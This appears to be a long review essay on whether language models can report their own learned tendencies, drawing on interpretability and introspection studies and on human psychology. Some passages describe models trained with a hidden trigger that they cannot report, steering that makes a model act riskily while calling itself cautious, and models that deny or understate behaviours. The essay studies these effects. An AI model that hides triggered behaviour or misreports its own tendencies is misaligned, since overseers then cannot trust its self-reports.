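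We can be less sure that training finds an existing concept than that one direction is enough. For tasks other than risk, the learned directions had no recognizable words near them. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to treat a code name as a specific mathematical function, repeated training runs produced quite different directions that all worked.

A single direction can also produce a behavior that the model can't report. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the message. Adding one fixed direction at the last token produced nearly perfect behavior on new examples, possibly because it made the model attend to the trigger. Yet the model did worse than the original Gemma when the researchers asked about the trigger. The model may have no existing concept of "risky after this particular phrase" for the training to use.

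### Talking about risk and taking it

If the same concept of risk shaped both what a model says and what it does, pushing the model toward that concept should affect both. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. They built directions in nine ways and added each one while the model played two gambling games and, separately, while it answered two personality questionnaires. In one game, the player decides how far to pump up a balloon that earns more with each pump but may burst.

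The table shows in how many combinations of model, method and test the direction had a clear effect, compared with random directions.

| What the direction came from | Effect on choices | Effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking or broader personality types | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

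Only the directions from instructions reliably affected both. Much of their effect on choices came from cues such as "choose larger numbers", and only 32% of it remained after the researchers removed these cues.

The directions that changed choices and those that changed questionnaire answers were nearly unrelated. By adding one of each, the researchers could make a model act more riskily while describing itself as more cautious, or the reverse. Depending on the model, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of such attempts.

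This seems to contradict Wang's result, where a direction trained on choices changed the model's self-description, but the two kinds of direction may represent different things. Kocielnik's directions came from a model's choices in one game and kept only 7% of their strength in the other, so they may have represented something like "turn over more cards" rather than "take risks". Wang's training covered many kinds of gamble, so a direction that represented risk in general would have helped more. Kocielnik and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning may strengthen a weak link between a behavior and the model's description of it. Either way, a model may have a word for a tendency without that word being connected to the behavior.

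### Reports that come after choices

Reports of random weights need a different explanation, since a single constant push could not make a model favor low ceilings for one character and high ceilings for another. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, David Atkinson, Dillon Plunkett and David Bau examined how such reports develop. They trained adapters on choices for 100 characters, as in Plunkett's experiment, and tested the model at several points during training.

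| Training steps (Qwen3, 32 billion parameters) | Choices and intended weights | Reports and weights fitted to choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

After 1,000 steps, the model had learned most of the preferences but described them poorly. By 3,000 steps, its choices had improved a little and its reports had improved a lot, without any training on reports.

Training replaced the model's original common-sense preferences with arbitrary ones, and its reports took longer than its choices to reflect the new preferences. In smaller Qwen3 models, the reports never did, and in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters they ended up negatively correlated with the choices, which the researchers could not explain.

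The early version of the large model had at least some of the information. In another test, the researchers let the model reason in writing before it reported its weights, and its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training. It may have tried out some choices in writing and inferred the weights from them, as an outsider could. Without written reasoning, the information had to reach the report through processing inside the network.

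To find where the adapter stored the preferences, Atkinson and colleagues removed it one group of layers at a time, starting from either end of the 64 layers, and noted at which layers the choices and reports deteriorated. Both deteriorated five or six layers earlier in the version that reported accurately than in the version that did not. Training seems to have moved the preferences to earlier layers. The researchers speculate that the network already has mechanisms for putting information into words, and that the preferences must be present early enough for those mechanisms to use them.

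The researchers tested this idea by controlling where a model could store what it learned. After they trained all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, the model could not report its preferences accurately. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports were much more accurate, and its choices still correlated with the intended weights at 0.75 or better.

Fewer trainable parameters might have helped for some other reason, so they also did the reverse and trained only the later layers. The correlation between reports and choices was then about zero or negative. This is stronger evidence than the layer removal, because it shows that restricting where a model learns can determine whether it learns to report. A failed report therefore doesn't prove that a model of that size can't give a better one.

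The results partly held for another family of models. In Gemma-4 with 31 billion parameters, the preferences again affected earlier layers in the adapter that reported accurately. But within a single training run, reports either improved together with the choices or stayed poor, instead of lagging behind them. Learning to report therefore doesn't require a delay.

### Do choosing and reporting use the same parts?

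Accurate reports could still come from a separate store of facts about the characters, so Atkinson and colleagues compared the parts of an adapter that mattered for choosing with the parts that mattered for reporting.

The researchers froze the versions of the model from steps 1,000 and 3,000 and trained a small adapter on each for a single new character. The two adapters in a pair had the same data and starting values. The researchers kept 32 pairs in which both adapters led to accurate choices but only the one on the later version led to accurate reports.

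Next, they gradually turned each small adapter up from zero to full strength and estimated how much every part contributed to the model's answer, once for choices and once for reports. The cosine similarity between the two lists of contributions averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. In accurate reporters, contributions to both choices and reports peaked at layer 38. In inaccurate reporters, contributions to reports also peaked at layer 38, but contributions to choices peaked at layer 49, too late to affect the reports.

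These contributions are estimates, so the researchers checked them by turning on only the parts that mattered most for one task and having the model do the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than inaccurate ones to recover a given share of the adapter's effect. Even randomly chosen parts recovered more of the effect in accurate reporters.

An average of 0.34 still leaves a lot that the two tasks don't share. The scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters also overlapped, so a low score doesn't show that a model's reports are wrong. Atkinson and colleagues point out that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose description happens to be right but doesn't come from whatever drives its choices.

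The two groups could also differ in ways unrelated to accuracy, because all the accurate reporters were built on the later version of the model and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version. Comparing only the 100 characters built on the earlier version avoids this problem. Among them, those with more similar lists also tended to have more accurate reports, but the correlation was only 0.20, and the data are compatible with a correlation near zero.

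### A rate that no single run contains

Blandfort and Pawar propose a reason why the models in their study predicted their own unplanted tendencies so poorly. When a model processes a prompt, its activations contain information about the answer it is about to give. A suitably trained model can use this information to predict, for example, the second word of its answer. But how often the model gives in to users on law questions depends on what it would do across hundreds of conversations, and the network processes only one of them at a time.

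According to this hypothesis, the parameters would produce the rate over many runs, but no activation represents "about 30%", so a report can't be based on one. Fine-tuning could still teach the model to say "about 30%" when asked about law, but only as a memorized fact.

Blandfort and Pawar offer this as an interpretation rather than a finding. Their main evidence comes from training four models on 30,000 examples of predicting a property of a single answer, much as Binder and colleagues had done. The table shows how the training affected the models' predictions of single answers and their reports of how often they behave in certain ways.

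| Model | Single answers predicted correctly | Correlation of reported and actual rates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting single answers, and none became much better at reporting rates. The hypothesis predicts this result, but it would also occur if the models had learned only a narrow skill. Fine-tuning often improves the trained skill and little else, whether or not the model has the information needed for a related skill.

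The hypothesis can't apply to every tendency that spans many situations. A taste for risk and a character's preference for low ceilings both do, but training seems to have created or found something compact for each that the network can use every time, such as a direction or a stored weight. The rate at which a model gives in on law questions may result from its uncertainty about law, its politeness and the user's wording, with no single part of the network representing the total. If this is right, how a model acquired a tendency matters less than whether the network represents it in one place. Even a tendency from pretraining could be reportable if it had such a representation.

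Blandfort and Pawar suggest several ways to test their idea. One is to ask a model for a prediction about each test item separately, then compare the average with the overall rate it states when it sees all the items together. If the difficulty lies in combining many cases, the average should be more accurate. A more direct test would be to train a simple statistical program to predict the model's rates from its activations as it answers questions about itself. If the program succeeded where the model failed, the activations would contain information that the model's answer did not reflect.

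Such a gap between activations and answers occurs in other tasks. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a concept to the activations of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and asked whether it noticed anything. The model normally answered no, though its activations contained a clear signal of the change that faded in the last few layers. When given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. A poor self-report alone therefore can't show that the network contains nothing to report.

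### When training teaches the sentence too

An accurate report might not depend on the tendency it describes, even if both appeared after the same training. Suppose a bank's training program includes one course that teaches a loan officer to reject applicants with large debts and another that has her memorize the sentence "I am strict about debt". The sentence is true, but she would keep saying it even if she later became lenient.

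Fine-tuning that makes a model choose risky gambles could also make it more likely to call itself "bold". Researchers would see both change together and might conclude that the behavior caused the description, when the training had caused each separately.

The difference matters most to someone relying on the model's reports when conditions change. A report that depends on the behavior should change with it, but one that training installed separately could stay the same after further training, or in an unfamiliar situation, even though the behavior is different.

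Neither Betley's experiments nor Plunkett's settle the matter, because correlations between behavior and reports, however high, can't distinguish these possibilities.

The single-direction results narrow down the possible explanations. Adding one direction at one layer changes the self-description and, at least for risk, also the choices, so the two need not depend on separate changes scattered through the network. But the direction may still affect them along separate paths. In the simplified calculation above, v makes the word "bold" more likely, and would do so even if the part that compares gambles were broken. The model would then be describing a concept that usually makes it take risks, without checking whether the concept is having that effect.

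In Atkinson's results, the early version of the model made good choices but gave poor reports, so a model can learn a behavior without learning to describe it accurately. Models that reported accurately also used more of the same parts for choosing and reporting. But those shared parts might hold a fact such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which the model looks up for both tasks. Changing that fact would change both the choices and the reports, so the reports would depend on something that drives the behavior. The model would not, however, have to observe itself weighing ceiling height in any particular choice.

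Training that changes a model's statements can also change its behavior. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes training a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behavior improved even when nobody interrupted it, although the training had not included that behavior. Removing the representations the training had added, such as "honest" and "integrity", largely undid the improvement. In this case, the model's statements and behavior seem to have depended on the same representations.

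### Changing an internal state directly

Researchers can get around the problem by changing something inside the model that has no obvious connection to the correct answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey told Claude models that he might inject a thought into their activations, then asked whether they noticed one. In one case, he injected a direction for text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time.

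*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions an argument that this is the strongest existing test against the problem of separate causes. A direction for capital letters has nothing to do with the idea of receiving an injection, so it shouldn't directly make the model say "yes, I notice one". Naming the concept is weaker evidence, because the injection makes the model more likely to mention capital letters or shouting anyway.

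Detecting an injection and naming it seem to be separate abilities. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, when a large Qwen model correctly detected an injection but named the wrong concept, about three quarters of its guesses were "apple". With some settings, injections also made the model claim more often that it felt as though it had hands. But it claimed to detect injected thoughts even more often, so a general tendency to say yes was not the whole explanation.

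Singh and colleagues object that the models may detect only that something is unusual. They added a condition in which they left the model's activations unchanged but wrote in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as an injected thought. Even when the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models could not reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from manipulated activations. Lindsey's models may have been able to, but his experiment did not test this.

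A later experiment made it harder for models to succeed by sensing that something was odd. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, showed models ten labeled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The text was the same every time, and the model had to answer immediately with the label of the affected word or "none". Three models chose the right word 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for random guessing. The researchers had selected concepts that the models located well, so these figures are not typical of all concepts. When they injected random directions of the same strength instead, accuracy fell below chance, which suggests that the size of the disturbance was not enough for the models to locate it.

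Zou and colleagues also traced the answers to two small groups of components. One group, in the middle layers, influenced whether the model reported a change, and the other, in a later layer, influenced which word it named. When they gave the two groups signals from injections at different words, the model usually named the word indicated by the later-layer group. Restoring the middle-layer group to its normal state made the model more likely to answer "none", even when the later-layer group still carried information about the injection's location.

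This shows in some detail how an internal change can lead to a correct report. Singh and colleagues would still ask whether the model represents the change as a change in its own state, since an alarm can respond to a change without doing so. A more pressing limitation for predicting whether a model can report its tendencies is that an injected concept is a brief disturbance, while a preference for certain applicants is part of how the model ordinarily works.

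A comparable test of a tendency would change it directly and check whether the report changes too. Suppose researchers had located the part of a lending model that determines how much income counts. They could weaken that part without any further training, confirm that income now has less effect on the model's decisions, and ask it in a new conversation how much each factor counts. The reported weight for income should fall, while the others should stay about the same. If earlier training had taught the model its report separately from the tendency, the reported weight for income would not change, because there would be no new training to update it. The researchers should also make an equally large change that doesn't affect the decisions, and check that the report stays the same.

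## Where does the comparison with people break down?

A report that passed such a test would depend on the model's behavior, but the model would still have reached it differently than a person would. The loan officer tried out rules of thumb while she was learning, she remembers last week's files, and when she says "I" it is clear whom she means. A language model differs from her in each respect. Some of these differences matter less than they first seem to, while others have no close parallel in psychology.

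### Learning from bare examples

People who learn categories from labels alone can sometimes state the rule, usually because they have been testing possible rules. Fine-tuning involves no such testing, yet Betley's risk-taking models could describe themselves as bold the first time anyone asked.

The closest human parallel may be the students who named Tide after memorizing "ocean-moon". The word pair made one answer more likely without giving them a rule, and they almost never mentioned it. But Nisbett and Wilson asked the students why they had named Tide, while Betley and colleagues asked their models what they tended to choose. The students could probably have said which detergent they tended to name. The models might have done as badly as the students if asked what made them bold. So the models' success does not show that they know the causes of their choices better than people do.

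Plunkett's models are harder to match with a human result. GPT-4o could partly report five weights. None of the people who learned the diagonal boundary could describe it, even though it combined only two properties. The materials may explain the difference, since the attributes of a condo already have names. Psychologists could test this by having people learn Macbeth's taste in condos from feedback alone and then asking them for the five weights.

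### More training and more practice

Practice can make people less able to describe what they do, but Qwen3-32B began to report its behavior accurately after longer training. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a related result from five versions of a model, taken at different points as it learned to answer in French only when a trigger appeared. The early versions hardly ever reported the behavior. From step 120, the model followed the trigger fairly reliably (at least 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1) and reported the behavior more than half the time. If it had merely been echoing its training data, it should have reported the behavior as soon as it had seen the examples.

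The French-speaking model's reports appeared along with the behavior, while those of the Qwen models in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* came much later or not at all. More training can therefore lead to accurate reports but does not guarantee them.

The contrast with people is also weaker than it looks. Beilock and Carr's expert golfers still gave fuller general descriptions of how to putt than novices did. Researchers asked the models only for general descriptions, and for that kind of report, experience went with better reports in both golfers and models. But unlike the models, the golfers had probably had lessons.

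Researchers could test this more fairly by giving a model a written rule in its prompt, fine-tuning it on its own answers until it follows the rule without the prompt, and checking whether it can still state the rule as training continues. Without such a test, the human research on practice gives no good reason to expect a model's reports to get better or worse.

### Watching oneself

In the 1960s, the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people often learn their own attitudes by observing what they do, much as an outsider would. According to his self-perception theory, they do this when their feelings are weak or unclear. A man who isn't sure whether he likes jazz may notice that he plays it every evening and conclude that he likes it.

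Bem used the theory to reinterpret a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. Students spent an hour on dull tasks, and the researchers then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. The students who got $1 later rated the tasks more favorably than those who got $20. Festinger and Carlsmith thought that lying for so little money had made the students uncomfortable, and that the students had relieved this "cognitive dissonance" by changing their minds about the tasks. Bem thought the students had reasoned that nobody would say such a thing for a dollar unless it was true. When he described the experiment to people who had not taken part, they guessed the same difference between the groups.

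Dissonance theory and Bem's account proved hard to separate by experiment. Greenwald (1975) discusses experiments that reminded people of their original opinion. If dissonance causes people to change their minds, a reminder should increase the change because it makes the conflict more obvious. If people infer their opinion from their behavior, a reminder should reduce the change because they no longer need to infer it. Greenwald doubted that such tests could decide between the theories. Around the same time, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper found that people did not change their minds if they could blame their discomfort on a pill. This favors dissonance where people act against a clear opinion, but Bem's account remains plausible where they had no clear opinion.

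A model in a new conversation has no behavior of its own to observe, so its closest human counterpart is someone with severe amnesia. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* (Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues, 2016) reviews several such patients. A motorcycle accident changed the personality of one man, known as K.C., and left him unable to recall a single event from his life. When he rated himself on a list of traits more than ten years later, his ratings resembled his mother's ratings of his present personality, not her ratings of his personality before the accident.

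K.C. may have slowly absorbed facts about his new self, perhaps from what other people said. This explanation is less convincing for another patient, D.B., whose general knowledge of his own life had also suffered. His ratings of himself matched his daughter's ratings of him, but his ratings of her did not match her own. Juskenaite and colleagues suggest that such patients imagine a situation and notice how they feel inclined to act. This "introspective computation", as they call it, resembles Binder's proposal that a model predicts its answer by internally working out how the answer would begin. They acknowledge that nobody has tested patients soon after a change of personality, before they could learn about it in other ways.

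Patients like D.B. are rare, but *Sameness and the self* describes extensive evidence that people who cannot recall events can still know their own traits. A missing record therefore doesn't rule out an accurate self-report, but it can leave the report out of date. K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease, described her personality as it was before her illness. A model might similarly keep giving a self-description from earlier training after fine-tuning has changed its behavior.

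When Blandfort and Pawar gave models a record of their own behavior, which they otherwise lack, their predictions improved, as Bem would expect. But another model with the same record predicted their behavior better, whereas in Bem's theory a person observes herself at least as well as a stranger would. The models also predicted their own behavior no better after reading their own record than after reading another model's.

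This difference mainly affects how we compare scores. After training on accurate reports, Plunkett's models did almost as well as the people who chose between homes, but the people could draw on memories of a hundred choices, and the models had no such memories.

### Trained self-descriptions

Like Nisbett and Wilson's participants, a model has learned theories about what causes behavior, but its developers also train it on what to say about itself.

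In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced one such statement to its origin, using small models whose developers had published the training text and intermediate versions. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a collection of 383 billion tokens that predates most chatbots. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a newer collection of pretraining text, and about 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues used to train a model called OLMo 2 to act as an assistant. OLMo 2 referred to itself as an AI in 1.8% of its responses to test prompts before training on those dialogues, and in 31.1% afterward.

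A further stage trained OLMo 2 to favor answers that evaluators preferred over ones they rejected. This halved how often it claimed to be conscious when asked directly, from 25.2% to 12.4%. But the evaluators could see only the text, not the model's internal states. Šekrst argues that the training would have produced denials at the same rate whether they were true or false, so a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained claim. The same argument applies to a model's reports of its behavior, although researchers can at least check those against what the model does.

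Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) studied such training more widely in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*. They gave a 48-item questionnaire to 67 models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On items about warmth and happiness, such as "even little things can make me happy", agreement rose in 62 of the 67 models, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement with items about distress or loss of control hardly changed on average, though among trained assistants the larger models agreed less. In an earlier sample, the quarter of models that claimed the least distress could give the distress items higher ratings, averaging 0.47 when answering as a typical person, but averaged only 0.19 when answering for themselves.

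People also answer questionnaires in ways that make them look good. Plisiecki and colleagues see models' answers as a version of this in which the impression is managed by the people who prepared the training data instead of by the respondent. A loan officer who denies being biased may be more candid in an anonymous survey. She may also sincerely believe she is unbiased, since mentally healthy people tend to rate themselves more favorably than others rate them. A model has no reputation to protect in the conversation and, as far as anyone can tell, no private opinion that it would share if it felt safe. This may be why Blandfort and Pawar gained nothing from a survey technique that lets respondents conceal an embarrassing answer.

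Training doesn't always make a model describe itself favorably. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, harmful models rated themselves harmful. The flattering bias therefore comes from particular training, and other training can outweigh it.

Developers can write the self-description first and then train the model to match it. In *Open Character Training* (2025), models that had already learned an intended character wrote biographies of themselves and talked with themselves. Training on 12,000 of these texts then taught them finer details of the character. In one biography, the model wrote that "Llama" is short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI", although Meta derived the name from "Large Language Model Meta AI". If such training works, a model's account of its character may become accurate because the account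 helped to form the character. People also try to live up to their descriptions of themselves, but they rarely rehearse them so systematically.

Models can sometimes describe what fine-tuning did to them, so a model that denies having experiences may only be reporting that it learned to deny them. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of denials of consciousness in 115 models, draws the broader conclusion that we cannot trust such a model about its other states. Šekrst does not go that far, and the experiments on planted behaviors give a reason to be cautious about that conclusion. GPT-4o had already gone through OpenAI's ordinary assistant training when Betley and Plunkett fine-tuned it, and it could still describe its new tendencies. Evidently, a model trained to deny one thing can still report accurately on others.

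### Which character is speaking?

A loan officer may be strict at work and indulgent with her children, but she knows that both descriptions apply to her. A single language model can write as an assistant, a pirate or a loan officer, and these characters may have different tendencies.

The finished OLMo 2 assistant, which has about a billion parameters, described itself very differently depending on the request. When Šekrst asked it 25 times whether it was conscious, it answered no 23 times. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it answered yes 19 times out of 25. Asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25 entries, with walks by a river and waking to birdsong. Šekrst compares this with an actress who would say she is Danish while performing in *Hamlet*. But the actress has a life offstage, where the question of whether she is Danish has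 an ordinary answer, and it isn't clear that the model has anything equivalent.

When Šekrst removed the hidden formatting markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the model's references to itself as an AI fell from 33.8% to 5.2%, and its claims to be conscious in answer to a direct question rose from 8.0% to 32.4%. Larger assistants may be steadier because they have had much more training in a consistent character.

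*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) tested a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a dragon and a pirate. It then judged whether it had written each summary, answering as each character and as the ordinary assistant. The assistant claimed the librarian's summaries with an average probability of 0.89 but the pirate's with only 0.05. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with 0.30. The same network had written all the summaries, so "Did you write this?" had no single answer that held for every character.

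For the most distinctive characters, the best indicator of whether a character claimed a text as its own was usually how much more predictable the text was to that character than to the assistant. G. also tried each of the 22 characters as the standard of comparison instead of the assistant, and none worked as well overall. The model may therefore treat the assistant as its normal self and other characters as departures from it, but this evidence is correlational and comes from one model.

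In contrast, *Slot Machines* (2026) found that models internally represent an assistant's description of itself in much the same way as a description of anyone else. The study tested traits stated in the conversation, and tendencies learned in training may work differently. But the result fits Betley's finding that risk-taking models also called "my friend Lucy" a risk-taker.

A language model can play different characters, and a report that is accurate about one can be false about another. This makes it a more serious difference from people than the missing record. If a bank's model judges applications while playing a cautious loan officer, a description it gives as a general assistant may not apply to those judgments. Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring the behavior and asking for the report under the same instructions.

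### Reasoning that helps make the decision

People in the choice-blindness experiments explained a choice after making it, so their explanations could not have caused it. A model usually writes its reasoning before its answer. In the loan study, that reasoning helped produce the decision, so "confabulation" describes only what the reasoning left out.

The reasoning a model writes before it answers is better compared to people thinking aloud, which changed how students chose between gambles. The reasons a model gives later, when asked, are closer to what Nisbett and Wilson studied.

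Reasoning also means that a model can have two tendencies where an observer expects one. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, gave models ethical dilemmas with two options. They estimated how often a model chose each option after writing out its reasoning, how often it did so when answering at once, and what it predicted, without reasoning, that it would eventually choose. They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities with

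D = Σ p ln(p / q)

where p is the probability of each option after reasoning and q is the probability being compared with it. Suppose a model chooses option A 80% of the time after reasoning but 40% of the time when it answers at once, and predicts 70%. The distance is about 0.33 for the immediate answers and 0.03 for the prediction, so the model knows that reasoning will change its mind.

The predictions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were much closer to what it chose after reasoning than its immediate answers were. But asking for a prediction may simply have made the model consider the dilemma more carefully. The researchers suggested this explanation themselves, and they found that asking a Qwen model for a prediction spread its attention more widely over the text of the dilemma. More careful consideration would bring a model's answer closer to its reasoned choice without any self-knowledge.

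Across the study's four tests, models predicted their own behavior better than other models did, which careful thought alone would not explain. Those tests concerned individual responses, where Binder and colleagues had also found an advantage, rather than the overall rates that Blandfort and Pawar's models predicted poorly. Asking a model about its tendencies is difficult in practice because the correct answer to "What would you do?" may depend on whether reasoning is switched on.

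### What people and models have in common

Despite these differences, people and models both make the mistake of reporting whatever cause seems plausible when they lack better information. Song and colleagues, for example, asked four models about their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a program picks each word from those the model considers likely. Each model wrote a factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then said whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it. A high temperature seems a plausible cause of a crazy sentence, just as a noisy power saw seems likely to spoil a film.

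People and models also both do better with factors that have names. Singh and colleagues reexamined a task in which a model sees sentences labeled according to its own activations and has to label new ones. The sentences describe acts such as telling a crying baby "I hated her". Llama models did well when the labels followed a direction in the activations that separated right from wrong. The researchers then made the direction arbitrary by shuffling the moral labels before finding it. Accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common label, although the activations contained the arbitrary direction just as they had contained the moral one.

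The model could tell right from wrong by reading the sentences, so its success with the moral labels was not necessarily introspection. The same doubt applies to people, who find a factor with a familiar name easier to report partly because it is easier to guess. Some of what people and models share may therefore be skill at guessing.

The table compares how features of a tendency affect reports about it. The evidence ratings are judgments based on the studies described so far.

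| Feature | People | Models | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to name | Reported the listed attributes of homes well but could not describe a diagonal boundary | Reported risk-taking well, a taste for apples less well and arbitrary internal labels hardly at all | People: strong; models: moderate |
| Narrow | Often stated a simple rule learned from examples | Reported some planted behaviors but not others | People: moderate; models: weak |
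| Socially acceptable | Sometimes reported sensitive attitudes less accurately, but meta-analyses disagree | Understated their misbehavior compared with that of AI agents in general | People: mixed; models: moderate |
| Long trained | Described a practiced skill well but particular performances poorly | Reports improved in one large model but not in several smaller ones | People: moderate; models: weak |
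| Trained to deny | No close counterpart | Rarely admitted behaviors that an adapter could make them report | People: none; models: strong |

The evidence about narrow tendencies is weak for models because most narrow behaviors that researchers have planted also had ready names. To separate the effect of narrowness from that of having a name, researchers could train one model to prefer risk in many kinds of decision, a broad tendency that is easy to name, and another to prefer a particular odd combination of loan terms, a narrow tendency with no name. A correct report about one narrow behavior also gives little reason to expect a correct report about another, since the directions that Bozoukov and colleagues found were specific to each behavior.

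Human research helps least with the last row. An employee who has promised not to discuss her bank's lending rules still knows them, knows she is withholding them, and can usually say there is something she may not discuss. When a model has been trained to give a denial, the denial doesn't show whether the model has any such knowledge.
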